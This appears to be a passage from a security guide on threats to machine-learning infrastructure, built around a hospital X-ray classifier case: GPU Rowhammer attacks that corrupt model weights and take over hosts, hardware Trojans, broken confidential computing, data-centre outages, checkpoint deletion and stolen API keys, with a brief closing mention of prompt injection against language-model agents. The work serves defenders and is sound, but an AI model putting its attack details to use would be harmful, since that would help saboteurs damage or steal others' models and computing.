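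Wiz disclosed a different flaw in July 2025 and named it NVIDIAScape. When a container started, the toolkit ran a helper program on the host. The helper took some of its settings from the container's image, so a malicious image could make it run the attacker's code with the host's privileges. NVIDIA fixed this flaw too. Wiz estimated that each of the two flaws affected more than a third of cloud environments.

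Both attacks require someone to start a malicious image on a machine with a GPU. An organisation that runs only images it has built itself is at risk mainly from the outside images it builds on. The danger is greater for a provider that runs different customers' own images side by side, since any customer could use a malicious image to read the others' data and models.

A provider can limit this danger by giving each customer a separate virtual machine and running that customer's containers inside it. An attacker who escapes from a container then controls only their own virtual machine, and still needs a flaw in the hypervisor to reach other customers. This protection costs more because virtual machines take longer to start and make it harder to divide one GPU among several customers. The hospital group sends patients' X-rays to a rented cluster, so it should ask its provider what separates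 its containers from other customers' and be prepared to pay for its own virtual machine.

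## Hardware: shared accelerators, memory faults and the chip supply chain

A separate virtual machine keeps other customers' software away from the hospital group's training job. The job still runs on processors and memory that the group didn't make and has never seen. Hardware can fail its users in three ways, and each gives an opening to a different kind of attacker:

| Problem | Example | Access the attacker needs |
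|---|---|---|
| A flaw in honest hardware | Memory that loses data under heavy use | Permission to run a program on the same accelerator, by renting time on it or through a malicious package |
| A malicious change during design or manufacture | A hidden circuit, or altered firmware (the software built into a device) | A position at the designer, a supplier, the factory or a company that ships the device |
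| Physical access to a machine in use | A probe on the wires between two chips | Entry to the data centre, or a job there |

### Data left in accelerator memory

Programs that take turns on a GPU use the same small, fast working memory. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf showed in *LeftoverLocals* that some GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm did not clear this memory between programs, so one program could read values left by the previous one. If the previous program was a language model, an eavesdropper who knew which open model it was could use those values to reconstruct its reply to another user.

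Clearing the memory between programs fixes the problem, and manufacturers can often add this step with a software update. Rowhammer, a flaw that takes the same kind of access to exploit, is harder to fix because its cause is in the memory chips.

### How repeated reading flips a bit

An accelerator's main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. Reading a cell activates its whole row, which drains a little charge from nearby rows. The chip restores every row's charge at least about 30 times a second. A program that activates one row often enough between two refreshes can drain a cell in a nearby row until its bit changes. That bit may belong to someone else, even though the program reads only its own memory.

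Researchers discovered Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory more than a decade ago. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to demonstrate it on a separate graphics card. GPUs take about four times as long as ordinary processors to fetch data from memory, which leaves less time for repeated reads. The attack compensates by reading from many threads at once. It also reads extra rows to overload the chip's built-in defence, which refreshes the neighbours of frequently read rows but can track only a few rows at a time.

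The researchers tested an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud providers also rent out. It had 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory, with error correction switched off. They flipped eight bits across the four sections of memory they attacked. The same methods flipped none on a laptop RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre card with a different type of memory.

To damage a model, an attacker has to get its weights into memory that contains a weak bit, one that can be made to flip. Lin and colleagues assumed that attacker and victim take turns using the same card. The attacker finds a weak bit in their own memory and then releases that memory. A widely used memory manager gives released memory straight to the next program that requests it, so the victim's weights end up on the weak bit.

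The researchers tried this on five image classifiers with 1,000 categories and weights stored as 16-bit numbers. Two of the flips, labelled D1 and D3, had these effects on accuracy:

| Model | Before | After D1 | After D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 0.12% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 0.10% |

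Random guessing would give 0.1%, so a single flipped bit made the models roughly useless. These are the worst results from 50 attempts, each on a different weight, but with D1 eight attempts were enough on average. Two other flips lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point because they changed a less important part of the number.

### Why one bit can ruin a network

A 16-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction F. For most numbers, the value is:

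± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024)

Take a weight of 0.5:

- 0.5 = 2⁻¹, so E is 14, or 01110 in binary, and F is 0.
- Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, so E is now 30.
- The weight becomes 2^(30 − 15) = 2¹⁵ = 32,768.

Flipping the top exponent bit of a 16-bit floating-point weight of 0.5 makes the weight 65,536 times as large, while flipping the lowest fraction bit changes it only to about 0.5005. The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, and most weights in trained networks are in that range, so an attacker doesn't have to choose carefully which weight to corrupt.

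Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products. A single weight of 32,768 can make the other products in the sum negligible, which distorts the input to later layers. With an input of 2, the product is 65,536, which exceeds the half-precision format's maximum of 65,504.

None of the bit flips in the GPUHammer experiment hit the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so models with 32-bit weights lost little accuracy. The researchers expected to find such flips if they searched more of the memory.

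### What error correction does and costs

Memory with an error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits so that it can repair some errors. A very simple code would store each bit four times, as 0000 or 1111. If one copy flips, 0001 is still closer to 0000, so the memory can repair it. If two flip, 0011 is equally close to both, so the memory can only report an error. If three flip, 0111 is closer to 1111, so the memory changes it to the wrong value. The A6000's code uses far fewer extra bits, but it has the same limits for each 16 bytes of data.

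Error-correcting code (ECC) would have repaired the single bit flips that GPUHammer produced. In Lin and colleagues' tests, ECC slowed machine-learning tasks by 3% to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory, or roughly 3 of the card's 48 gigabytes. A hospital could reasonably accept those losses, but the team later found two cloud companies that rented out cards of this kind with ECC off by default.

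NVIDIA recommended using error-correcting code (ECC) in July 2025. NVIDIA's newer Hopper and Blackwell cards with error correction inside the memory chips turn it on automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

### From the graphics card to the whole computer

In 2026, researchers used Rowhammer to take control of a machine rather than just to damage data. They attacked the page table, which translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations and so determines what memory the program can reach. NVIDIA's GPUs keep page tables in the same memory as users' data. If a flipped bit makes an entry in the attacker's page table point to another page table that the attacker can fill, the attacker can rewrite their own access rights and read or change anything in the GPU's memory.

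The attacker's next step is to reach the host, the computer that contains the card. A GPU can read and write host memory directly, but an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) can restrict that access to certain areas. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, that can access host memory only when the IOMMU is disabled, as it is in default BIOS settings. Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that both can give an attacker full administrator rights on the host.

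*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) took over the host with the IOMMU on. The GPU has to send messages to its driver on the host, so the IOMMU leaves an area of memory open for them. The driver copied these messages without checking a length that came from the GPU. A forged message could therefore overwrite the driver's own data and let an ordinary user's program gain full administrator rights.

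Control of the GPU alone also let the GPUBreach researchers copy a language model's weights. They reduced image classifiers' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero by changing one instruction in an NVIDIA software library. A hash check of the stored model would not have detected this change, because the weights were intact.

NVIDIA could close this route to the host by making its driver check every value it receives from the GPU, as Lin and colleagues recommend, though this would not stop the bit flips. But the attack assumed that ECC was off, so NVIDIA's 2025 advice still seemed sufficient.

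### An attack that gets past error correction

ECC stopped the earlier attacks because two or more flips almost never occurred close together. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, overcame it by producing far more flips. Earlier attacks spent as much effort on the rows that distracted the chip's defence as on the rows next to the target. GPUThor concentrates on the latter. The researchers compared the results on an A6000 with ECC off:

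| Attack | Flipped bits per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

With ECC off, the researchers found 387 places across four GPU models where two bits flipped within the same 16 bytes, and two places where three did. They could turn ECC on and repeat the test only on their own A6000, because the company that rented them the other three cards didn't offer that option.

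On that card, GPUThor caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. If a reset takes 18 minutes, as one study of cloud GPUs found, the card is out of use for about five and a half hours a day. After 18 hours, the card ran out of spare memory rows in one section and marked itself as defective.

GPUThor can also take over the host despite ECC. When two bits flip, the card detects the error but takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the attacker's program, which needs less than one. This worked only with the IOMMU off. When three bits flip, ECC miscorrects the data without reporting an error, so the program keeps running and can use the GPUBreach method even with the IOMMU on. On the A6000, the researchers found 26 usable double flips and only one usable triple flip, which was enough to take over the host with the IOMMU on.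 Preparation took four days and the attack itself less than two minutes.

OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, summarises NVIDIA's August response. NVIDIA recommends using ECC and IOMMU isolation together, and monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets. It says that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route to the host, though the triple flip makes "limit" the safer claim. Monitoring errors is useful because an attacker usually causes many harmless flips while looking for a usable one. But ECC's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and a triple flip may not be recorded at all.

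Some reports make the attack sound broader than the evidence supports. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says that GPUThor gives control of the host on all four cards with ECC on, but the researchers tested host takeover with ECC on only for the A6000. The same article says A100 cards may be vulnerable. Lin and colleagues argue that a triple flip would get past an A100's ECC, but the team has not published any flips on one. GPUThor also failed to flip bits on several other cards, including the L4, the L40 and the A30. Different memory or a better defence may protect those cards, or the attack may need a different pattern of reads to work on them.

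The hospital group should ask its provider which card it will get, whether ECC and the IOMMU are on, and whether other customers use the same card. A dedicated card would stop another customer from flipping bits in the group's data, but it wouldn't stop a malicious package in the group's own job from attacking the host.

### Hidden circuits and altered firmware

A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit added to a chip during design or manufacture. It can stay inactive until it receives a trigger, such as a particular number. Smith and Ingram write that Trojans in GPUs or TPUs could corrupt a model, add a backdoor or extract information.

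Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a well-made Trojan. If the trigger is one specific 64-bit number, a tester who tries a billion numbers a second needs up to 585 years to try them all. An owner who does find a Trojan can't remove it with an update. But the attacker needs access to a design or a factory years before the chip reaches its target, and may not be able to control who buys the chip.

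Smith and Ingram support their warning with a survey of research and don't describe a Trojan found in any accelerator. On that evidence, the threat to AI accelerators is plausible but has no confirmed case. The absence of cases is only mildly reassuring, since few buyers have the equipment to look inside a chip.

Firmware is easier to alter than hardware because it is software. It starts and manages the device, often before the operating system is running. Someone in the supply chain can change it before delivery, and an intruder with administrator rights may be able to do so later. Deleting every file on the server would not remove the change, so a company that rents out whole machines should restore the firmware between customers.

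Smith and Ingram give no confirmed case of malicious accelerator firmware either, but GPUBreach shows what it might do. A driver that accepts forged messages from a compromised GPU would presumably accept them from malicious firmware too. Manufacturers usually protect firmware by signing it, and the device checks the signature before running it. As with signed software, this fails if an attacker obtains the manufacturer's signing key.

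### Listening between processor and accelerator

Before an accelerator can run a model, the host has to send it the weights. In most servers, the weights travel over a connection called PCI Express (PCIe), traditionally without encryption. Encrypting the stored model file doesn't protect the weights on this connection, because the host decrypts the file before sending them.

In 2021, researchers exploited this in the Hermes attack. Smith and Ingram explain that someone with physical access to the machine can record its PCIe traffic and extract an entire neural network from it. The commands show how the layers are connected, and the data includes the weights. The copy is as accurate as the original. This was a laboratory demonstration, but it showed that encrypting a machine's disks isn't enough to keep a company's weights secret from someone who controls the machine.

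### Encrypted memory and signed reports

Confidential computing is meant to let customers use a machine without trusting its operator. It combines encrypted memory with attestation, a signed report of what the machine is running. The hospital group could use it for its training job as follows:

1. The provider starts a protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts its memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so the provider's administrators see only scrambled data.
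2. The processor and the accelerator record hashes of the firmware and other software they have started. They sign these with keys that trace back to their makers.
3. The hospital checks the signatures and compares the hashes with the ones it expects.
4. If everything matches, the hospital sends the key that unlocks the X-rays and the weights. Data between the processor and the accelerator also travels encrypted.

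Encrypting the connection defeats the Hermes attack, and the signed report can expose altered firmware. The report may not expose a hardware Trojan, because the chip containing the Trojan produces the report. Confidential computing also doesn't protect the hospital from its own software, since a malicious package inside the protected machine can read the same unencrypted data as the training program.

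NVIDIA's version of confidential computing also assigns each GPU to a single virtual machine. According to Lin and colleagues, this prevents GPUHammer from altering another customer's data. The GPUBreach team says the effect of confidential computing on its attack is unknown.

### Physical attacks since 2025

To keep large memories fast, Intel and AMD server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. They also don't fully check that the memory returns the latest version of the data. An attacker with access to the memory modules who can watch or redirect their traffic can therefore look for repeated values or replace a current value with an old one.

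Two groups demonstrated this in autumn 2025. In Battering RAM, researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham placed a circuit board costing about $50 between a memory module and its slot. The board behaved normally while the server started, then redirected some of the processor's requests. In TEE.fail, a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used equipment costing less than $1,000 to record traffic to DDR5, the newer type of server memory. By matching repeated values, they recovered secret keys, in some cases including those that Intel's processors use to sign their reports.

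With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. TEE.fail showed that this also undermines NVIDIA's confidential computing, because a customer relies on the processor's report to know that the accelerator is attached to a protected virtual machine.

Intel and AMD replied that attacks of this kind fall outside their threat models, the lists of attacks that a product should withstand. This is consistent, because neither company had promised to resist someone who adds hardware to the memory slots. But many customers want confidential computing because they don't trust the provider, who has access to those slots, so the exclusion removes much of the benefit for them. Customers who mainly fear a remote intruder or a dishonest administrator without access to the building lose much less.

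An attacker can buy a server, extract its signing key at home and use the key to sign a false report for a machine somewhere else, so guards and cameras at the data centre don't prevent the attack. The hospital group should therefore check both that the signature is valid and that the report comes from a processor its provider has registered. This requires some of the trust in the provider that confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

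## Operational disruption: outages, sabotage and stolen computing time

An attacker inside a data centre can do harm without reading anything from its machines, by cutting their power or destroying them. A remote intruder can stop the machines, slow them down or use them for something else. These attacks cause four kinds of harm:

| Harm | What the owner notices | In the hospital group | What ends it |
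|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | The service doesn't respond | Radiologists read scans without the classifier | Restarting or replacing the service |
| Slowdown | The service works but takes longer | A two-second result takes two minutes | Finding and removing the cause |
| Loss of work | The results of earlier computing are gone | The data team repeats five days of training | Restoring a copy or redoing the work |
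| Diversion of resources | A stranger uses machines or services the owner pays for | The cloud bill includes someone else's jobs | Cancelling the stolen access |

One harm can turn into another. In an emergency department, a two-minute wait is as bad as an outage, and a cryptocurrency miner on the training cluster slows the training job. Loss of work is usually the most expensive harm, because the work is still lost after the attack ends.

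### Flooding and costly inputs

The simplest way to disrupt a service is to send it more requests than it can handle. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, the requests come from many machines, so blocking a few addresses does little to stop it. The attack is conventional because it works just as well on services that don't use machine learning, such as an online ticket shop.

An attacker can also send a few inputs crafted to make a model compute for longer. A language model runs its network once for each token of its answer, so an input that leads to a 4,000-token answer instead of a 200-token one takes roughly twenty times as many runs. This is an attack on learning because it depends on how the trained model responds. The hospital's X-ray classifier is much less exposed because a typical image classifier does the same amount of arithmetic for every image.

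A limit on requests per user helps against flooding but not against a crafted input, which counts as only one request. A limit on the length of each answer restricts how much computing time that request can use, but it also cuts short the long answers some users need.

### The attacks DeepSeek reported

On Monday 27 January 2025, DeepSeek announced that it was limiting new registrations because of "large-scale malicious attacks". The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’* says performance had suffered since that morning. Existing users could still log in. According to CyberScoop, the company paused registration, then quickly reopened it with a warning that new users might have difficulty. TechTarget's *DeepSeek claims 'malicious attacks' disrupting AI service* reports that the difficulties continued on Tuesday.

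The known effects are a slowdown for everyone and a partial outage for new users. DeepSeek didn't specify the kind of attack, though news reports often call it a DDoS attack. A security expert mentioned DDoS to TechTarget, but only as one possibility. DeepSeek was also attracting a rush of genuine users that week, and outsiders can't tell how much of the disruption they caused without traffic figures.

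### When several services fail together

In the best-documented later disruption, several competing AI services failed at about the same time on the morning of 3 September 2026, with no known attacker. Most of the times and causes below come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). The entry for Cursor, a coding tool that runs on other companies' models, comes from International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

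| Service | Disruption (Pacific time) | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | From 6:30, for three and a half hours | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| Claude (Anthropic) | About 6:30 to 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 7:43 to 8:17, with more errors later | A routing error, for the first period |
| Cursor | During the Grok and Claude outages | The failures of Grok and Claude |

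SpaceXAI also apologised to unnamed "compute partners". Anthropic could be one of them, because it rents a whole data centre, Colossus 1, from Elon Musk's company for a reported $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). The timing fits, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed a connection. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* mentions a theory that Grok and Claude users moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI's routing error is a simpler explanation for at least the first part of its outage.

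Cursor is the clearest example of how an outage spreads, because its own systems had no fault. An attacker who shut down one shared data centre could disrupt every company that rents it, along with those companies' customers. ITPro quotes an analyst who advises businesses to arrange a second model provider. The hospital group would also have to ask where that provider runs its models, since two competing providers may rent the same data centre.

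### The strikes on Gulf data centres

The most destructive attack on cloud computing so far was a series of drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf, during the war that followed American and Israeli strikes on Iran. On 1 March 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, reported that "objects" had hit a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. About 60 of its services were down in the region, according to 404 Media. The next day AWS confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its sites in the UAE and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third site, in Bahrain. WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributes the strikes to Iran and reports that the water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

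Each AWS region has at least three availability zones, which are groups of data centres. The zones are far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one shouldn't affect the others. The strikes disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this defeated standard recovery plans, which rely on the other zones to take over. Such plans work well when failures are independent, as accidents mostly are, but an attacker can choose to hit two zones on the same day.

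The damage also spread through dependencies. *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* (Goel, 2026) reports that AWS prioritized its storage and database services because many of its other services need them. Some banks also had trouble, according to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel.

The outage later led to permanent data loss for some customers, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). After the March strikes AWS advised everyone in Bahrain to move to other regions, and most did so before disruption to a second zone in April made the whole Bahrain region unavailable. *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that AWS still listed 37 UAE services as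 disrupted at the end of April. On 15 September AWS said it had exhausted every option for restoring what customers had left in Bahrain. It also couldn't restore data that customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones.

None of these reports mentions a lost model or training run, but a checkpoint stored only in Bahrain would have been lost like any other file stored only there. The UAE is now reconsidering the design of a major AI data-centre project. According to The Times of Israel, the options include spreading out the buildings and putting some underground.

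### What a crash costs a training run

Large training runs often stop even when nobody attacks them, because the processors usually work in step and a single failure can halt all of them. The standard public example is Meta's *Llama 3* run on 16,384 GPUs, for which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, GPU memory 72 and software bugs 54.

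After a crash, the job restarts from its latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since. Frequent checkpoints reduce that repeated work, but each one takes time to save. Let C be the time a save takes, t the interval between saves and M the average time between failures:

- Saving takes up a share C/t of the running time.
- A failure is equally likely at any point between two saves, so it destroys t/2 of work on average. This happens once every M, which makes the share t/2M.
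- The total overhead is C/t + t/2M.

Saving more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives t = √(2CM).

In Meta's run, M was 54 days divided by 419, or about 186 minutes. Suppose a save takes three minutes and stops all training. The best interval is then √(2 × 3 × 186), or about 33 minutes. If an attacker doubles the failure rate, M falls to 93 minutes:

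| Situation | Interval | Time spent saving | Time spent repeating work | Total overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failures | 33 minutes | 9% | 9% | 18% |
| Twice as many failures, same interval | 33 minutes | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Twice as many failures, best new interval | 24 minutes | 13% | 13% | 25% |

An attacker who caused nearly eight extra crashes a day would delay the 54-day run by only about five days. On 16,384 GPUs, however, a five-day delay still amounts to about two million GPU-hours.

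The three-minute save time overstates the overhead. Meta reports that more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training, which by this formula means that a save took less than a minute. If the overhead were 10%, doubling the failure rate would raise it to about 14%.

### Newer and larger clusters

The formula also leaves out restart time, which matters more as clusters grow. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta. A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers and spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. Llama 3's interruption rate was about 3.8 a day per 1,000 servers, assuming eight GPUs per server.

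At 100,000 GPUs, the researchers expect a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of up to 10 minutes. That leaves as little as 8 minutes in every 18 for training, or 44%. An attacker who doubled the failure rate of such a run would cause a crash every 9 minutes, before the previous recovery had finished, and training would almost stop. The same attack delayed the smaller run by only a few days.

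Salpekar and colleagues address this by dividing the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs that train in parallel and regularly combine their results. When a machine fails, only its group restarts, and the others wait about three minutes instead of ten. This raises useful training time to 80%. With twice as many failures, roughly two thirds of the time would still be useful. They designed the method for faulty hardware, but it would also greatly reduce what a saboteur could gain by causing crashes.

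### Sabotage that resembles bad luck

A doubled failure rate would be obvious within a week, because the team would count more than 100 failures instead of the expected 54 or so. A smaller increase is harder to notice. If failures are independent, a total of 419 typically varies by chance by about 20 in either direction (the square root of 419). An intruder who caused 10% more crashes would add about 42 over the whole run, which is suspicious but not conclusive. The failure rate also changes for innocent reasons, such as a software update.

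That intruder wouldn't achieve much, however. In the example with three-minute saves, 10% more crashes would raise the overhead from 18% to just under 19% and delay the run by about 14 hours. At least on a cluster of this size, crashes frequent enough to cause a much longer delay would be easy to notice.

Sabotage that slows training is harder to notice than sabotage that stops it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* notes that one slow GPU can hold back thousands of others and is hard to detect because it still works. Slowdowns also have harmless causes. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a finding that background programs and network problems slow language-model training by about 35% on average, so an engineer who sees that kind of delay has no particular reason to suspect an intruder. Automation makes suspicion even less likely, because Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the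 54 days.

Wrong calculations are the hardest fault to trace. Worn or defective chips sometimes return incorrect numbers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Salpekar and colleagues attribute 37 interruptions to such corruption and other numerical errors, all of which they traced to seven machines. Each investigation took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values.

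None of these studies attributes a failure to sabotage, but they do suggest how to look for it. The numerical errors kept coming from the same few machines, whereas an intruder's interference might follow a particular login or job from one machine to another. A team can check for this by comparing the times of unexplained failures with its access logs, which takes little effort if the logs exist.

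### Deleting the checkpoints

In the Llama 3 example, an ordinary crash destroys about 17 minutes of work. If an intruder stops the job on its last day and deletes every checkpoint, all 54 days of work are lost, or 21 million processor-hours. It would take about 4,700 ordinary crashes to destroy as much. Repeating the run would cost $42 million at an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour.

Deleting the checkpoints doesn't erase a training run's progress while the job is still running, because the current state is also in the GPUs' memory and the next save will write it out again. The intruder also has to stop the job or wait for one of its regular crashes. A team that notices missing checkpoints therefore has a short time to save a new one somewhere safe.

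An offline backup, a copy that no one can reach with network credentials, limits the loss to the work done since the last copy. For Llama 3's largest model, with 405 billion weights, a checkpoint that stores three four-byte numbers per weight is 4.9 terabytes. Seven daily copies need 34 terabytes, which is cheap for a project of this size. The main expense is the daily labor of copying the files, disconnecting the copy and checking that it is readable. Daily copies reduce the worst loss from 54 days of work to about one.

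### Stolen computing time

Some intruders want a machine to keep running so they can use it. The ShadowRay attackers, for example, mostly installed cryptocurrency miners on the clusters they hijacked. Mining is profitable for the intruder even when it earns much less than the computing costs, because the victim pays for the computing. If an intruder uses the hospital group's cloud key to rent 100 extra GPUs at $2 an hour each, the group owes $4,800 a day, and the intruder makes a profit even if the mining earns only $500.

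A hijacked machine can also serve as a base for further attacks, as the Modal customer's server did in the Hugging Face breach.

Keys for language-model services are easier to exploit because the thief doesn't have to install anything. The thief sets up a relay, a server that accepts customers' requests and forwards them to the provider with the stolen key. The customers pay the thief a reduced price, and the provider bills the key's owner in full. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. The LiteLLM attackers collected keys for these services.

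How large the bill can get depends mainly on the key's limits. Suppose the hospital group's key allows a million tokens of output a minute, at $15 per million. A thief who uses all of it for 60 hours, from Friday evening to Monday morning, runs up $54,000. This is a maximum, and a thief who wanted the key to last would use less. The thief's traffic may also use up the key's allowance, so that the group's own requests fail, and the provider may suspend the account if the thief's customers break its rules.

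A spending limit of $2,000 a month would stop this theft after a little over two hours. It would also stop the hospital's draft reports until somebody raised the limit, so the theft would cause an outage. Giving each application its own key and spending limit reduces this problem. An alert at twice the usual daily spending doesn't interrupt the service, but it helps only if someone reads it at the weekend.

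### What protection costs

*LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run that used 60 servers and kept four spares, so about 6% of the machines were normally idle. Hardware failed almost every week, but the team could replace a failed server immediately and restart from the latest checkpoint. Spares work well against isolated failures, but they don't help against an attack on the building or on an administrator's account that controls all 64 servers.

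Protecting against those attacks requires a copy in another region, under separate credentials. Keeping a complete second system ready to take over can nearly double the cost. Storing only the data there is much cheaper, but the hospital group would then have to rent and set up new machines before it could recover. Careem, a company based in Dubai, moved its systems overnight after the March strikes, according to daily.dev. Laws on medical records may restrict which countries the hospital group can use, so it should find out which are allowed before it needs to move.

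AWS told its customers in March to carry out their recovery plans, and some probably discovered then that their plans didn't work. A team can test its plan beforehand by restoring a backup onto empty machines once or twice a year. For the hospital classifier, this means loading the saved model and running it on the test images, then resuming training from a checkpoint for an hour. The test takes perhaps two days of an engineer's time and a few hours on rented GPUs. It often shows that something is missing from the backup, such as the key needed to decrypt it.

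The hospital group should copy its labels offline first, because they took specialists many hours to produce and can't be downloaded again. Radiologists can read X-rays without the classifier for a day. They can also write the draft sentences themselves if the language-model provider fails, so a second provider may not be worth the money.

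## Should ordinary security come first?

The hospital group can't afford every protection, so it has to decide which to buy first. The case for starting with ordinary security has four steps:

1. Attackers take the cheapest route that gets them what they want.
2. Against most machine-learning systems in use, that route is conventional, such as a stolen key or an unpatched server.
3. Known controls close much of that route.
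4. So defenders should pay for those controls before they pay for protection against attacks on learning.

The fourth step doesn't quite follow from the other three, because a common attack may do little harm and a known control may cost more than it saves. To compare measures, the group can multiply the yearly chance of a harm by the loss it would cause and by the share of that loss the measure would prevent, then divide by the measure's cost. With invented figures:

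| Measure | Chance per year | Loss | Share prevented | Cost | Loss prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived keys and extra login checks | 10% | $2 million | 60% | $30,000 | $4.00 |
| Checks for doctored X-rays sent in by outsiders | 5% | $400,000 | 50% | $10,000 | $1.00 |
| Round-the-clock monitoring, once the keys are fixed | 4% | $2 million | 50% | $100,000 | $0.40 |

On these figures, the group should fix its keys first, but its next purchase should be a defence against an attack on learning. Monitoring comes last because better keys have already cut the chance of a break-in from 10% to 4%. Attackers may switch to the next easiest route when one is closed, which is another reason to review the order from time to time.

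### What attackers do to learned detectors

The best-known evidence for the first step comes from Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. A gradient shows how a model's output would change if each number in its input changed slightly, so an attacker can use it to choose which pixels to alter. Many published attacks depend on gradients. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples.

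They then studied a security company's deep-learning detector for phishing sites, which are fake pages that collect passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, which experts had to judge by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that have been around for decades.

In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort of an attack in queries, but a criminal may care more about the days of work.

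This supports the first step better than the second. The phishers didn't need gradients to confuse a learned detector, but they didn't need to break into a server either. Attackers can also easily imitate gradient methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one each time. Later papers sometimes repeat the slogan about gradients without testing it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), for instance, cites Apruzzese and colleagues to argue that gradient-based attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors, but offers no new evidence about real attackers.

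### What the 2026 incident figures show

IBM's yearly study of data breaches gives the most direct support for the second step. It draws on interviews about 602 breached organisations in 16 countries, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird says that 21% of them (about 126) reported an incident involving an AI model or application, up from 13% a year earlier. The most common causes were compromised applications, plug-ins or programming interfaces (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). If the two groups don't overlap, they account for just over half of the AI incidents.

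IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) adds that 92% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls for AI. Only 40% of organisations in the study reported using access controls on their AI models and data, so about 60% of those with an AI breach would be expected to lack them even if the controls made no difference. The gap still suggests that the controls help, unless organisations with good access controls are also better run in other ways. The study includes only organisations that had suffered a breach, so it can't show how often attackers target AI systems in general. IBM also has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells security products.

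The most expensive AI incidents were attacks on the models themselves. Model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, cost $6.07 million on average. Prompt injection, in which an attacker uses hostile text against a language model, cost $5.89 million. The average for all breaches was $4.99 million.

For AI agents, the second step may be wrong. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes a review by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The review and IBM's study are compatible because IBM counts breaches of any AI model or application, while OWASP looks at agents, many of which read emails and web pages written by strangers. Anyone who can email such an agent has an easier way to attack it than breaking into the system.

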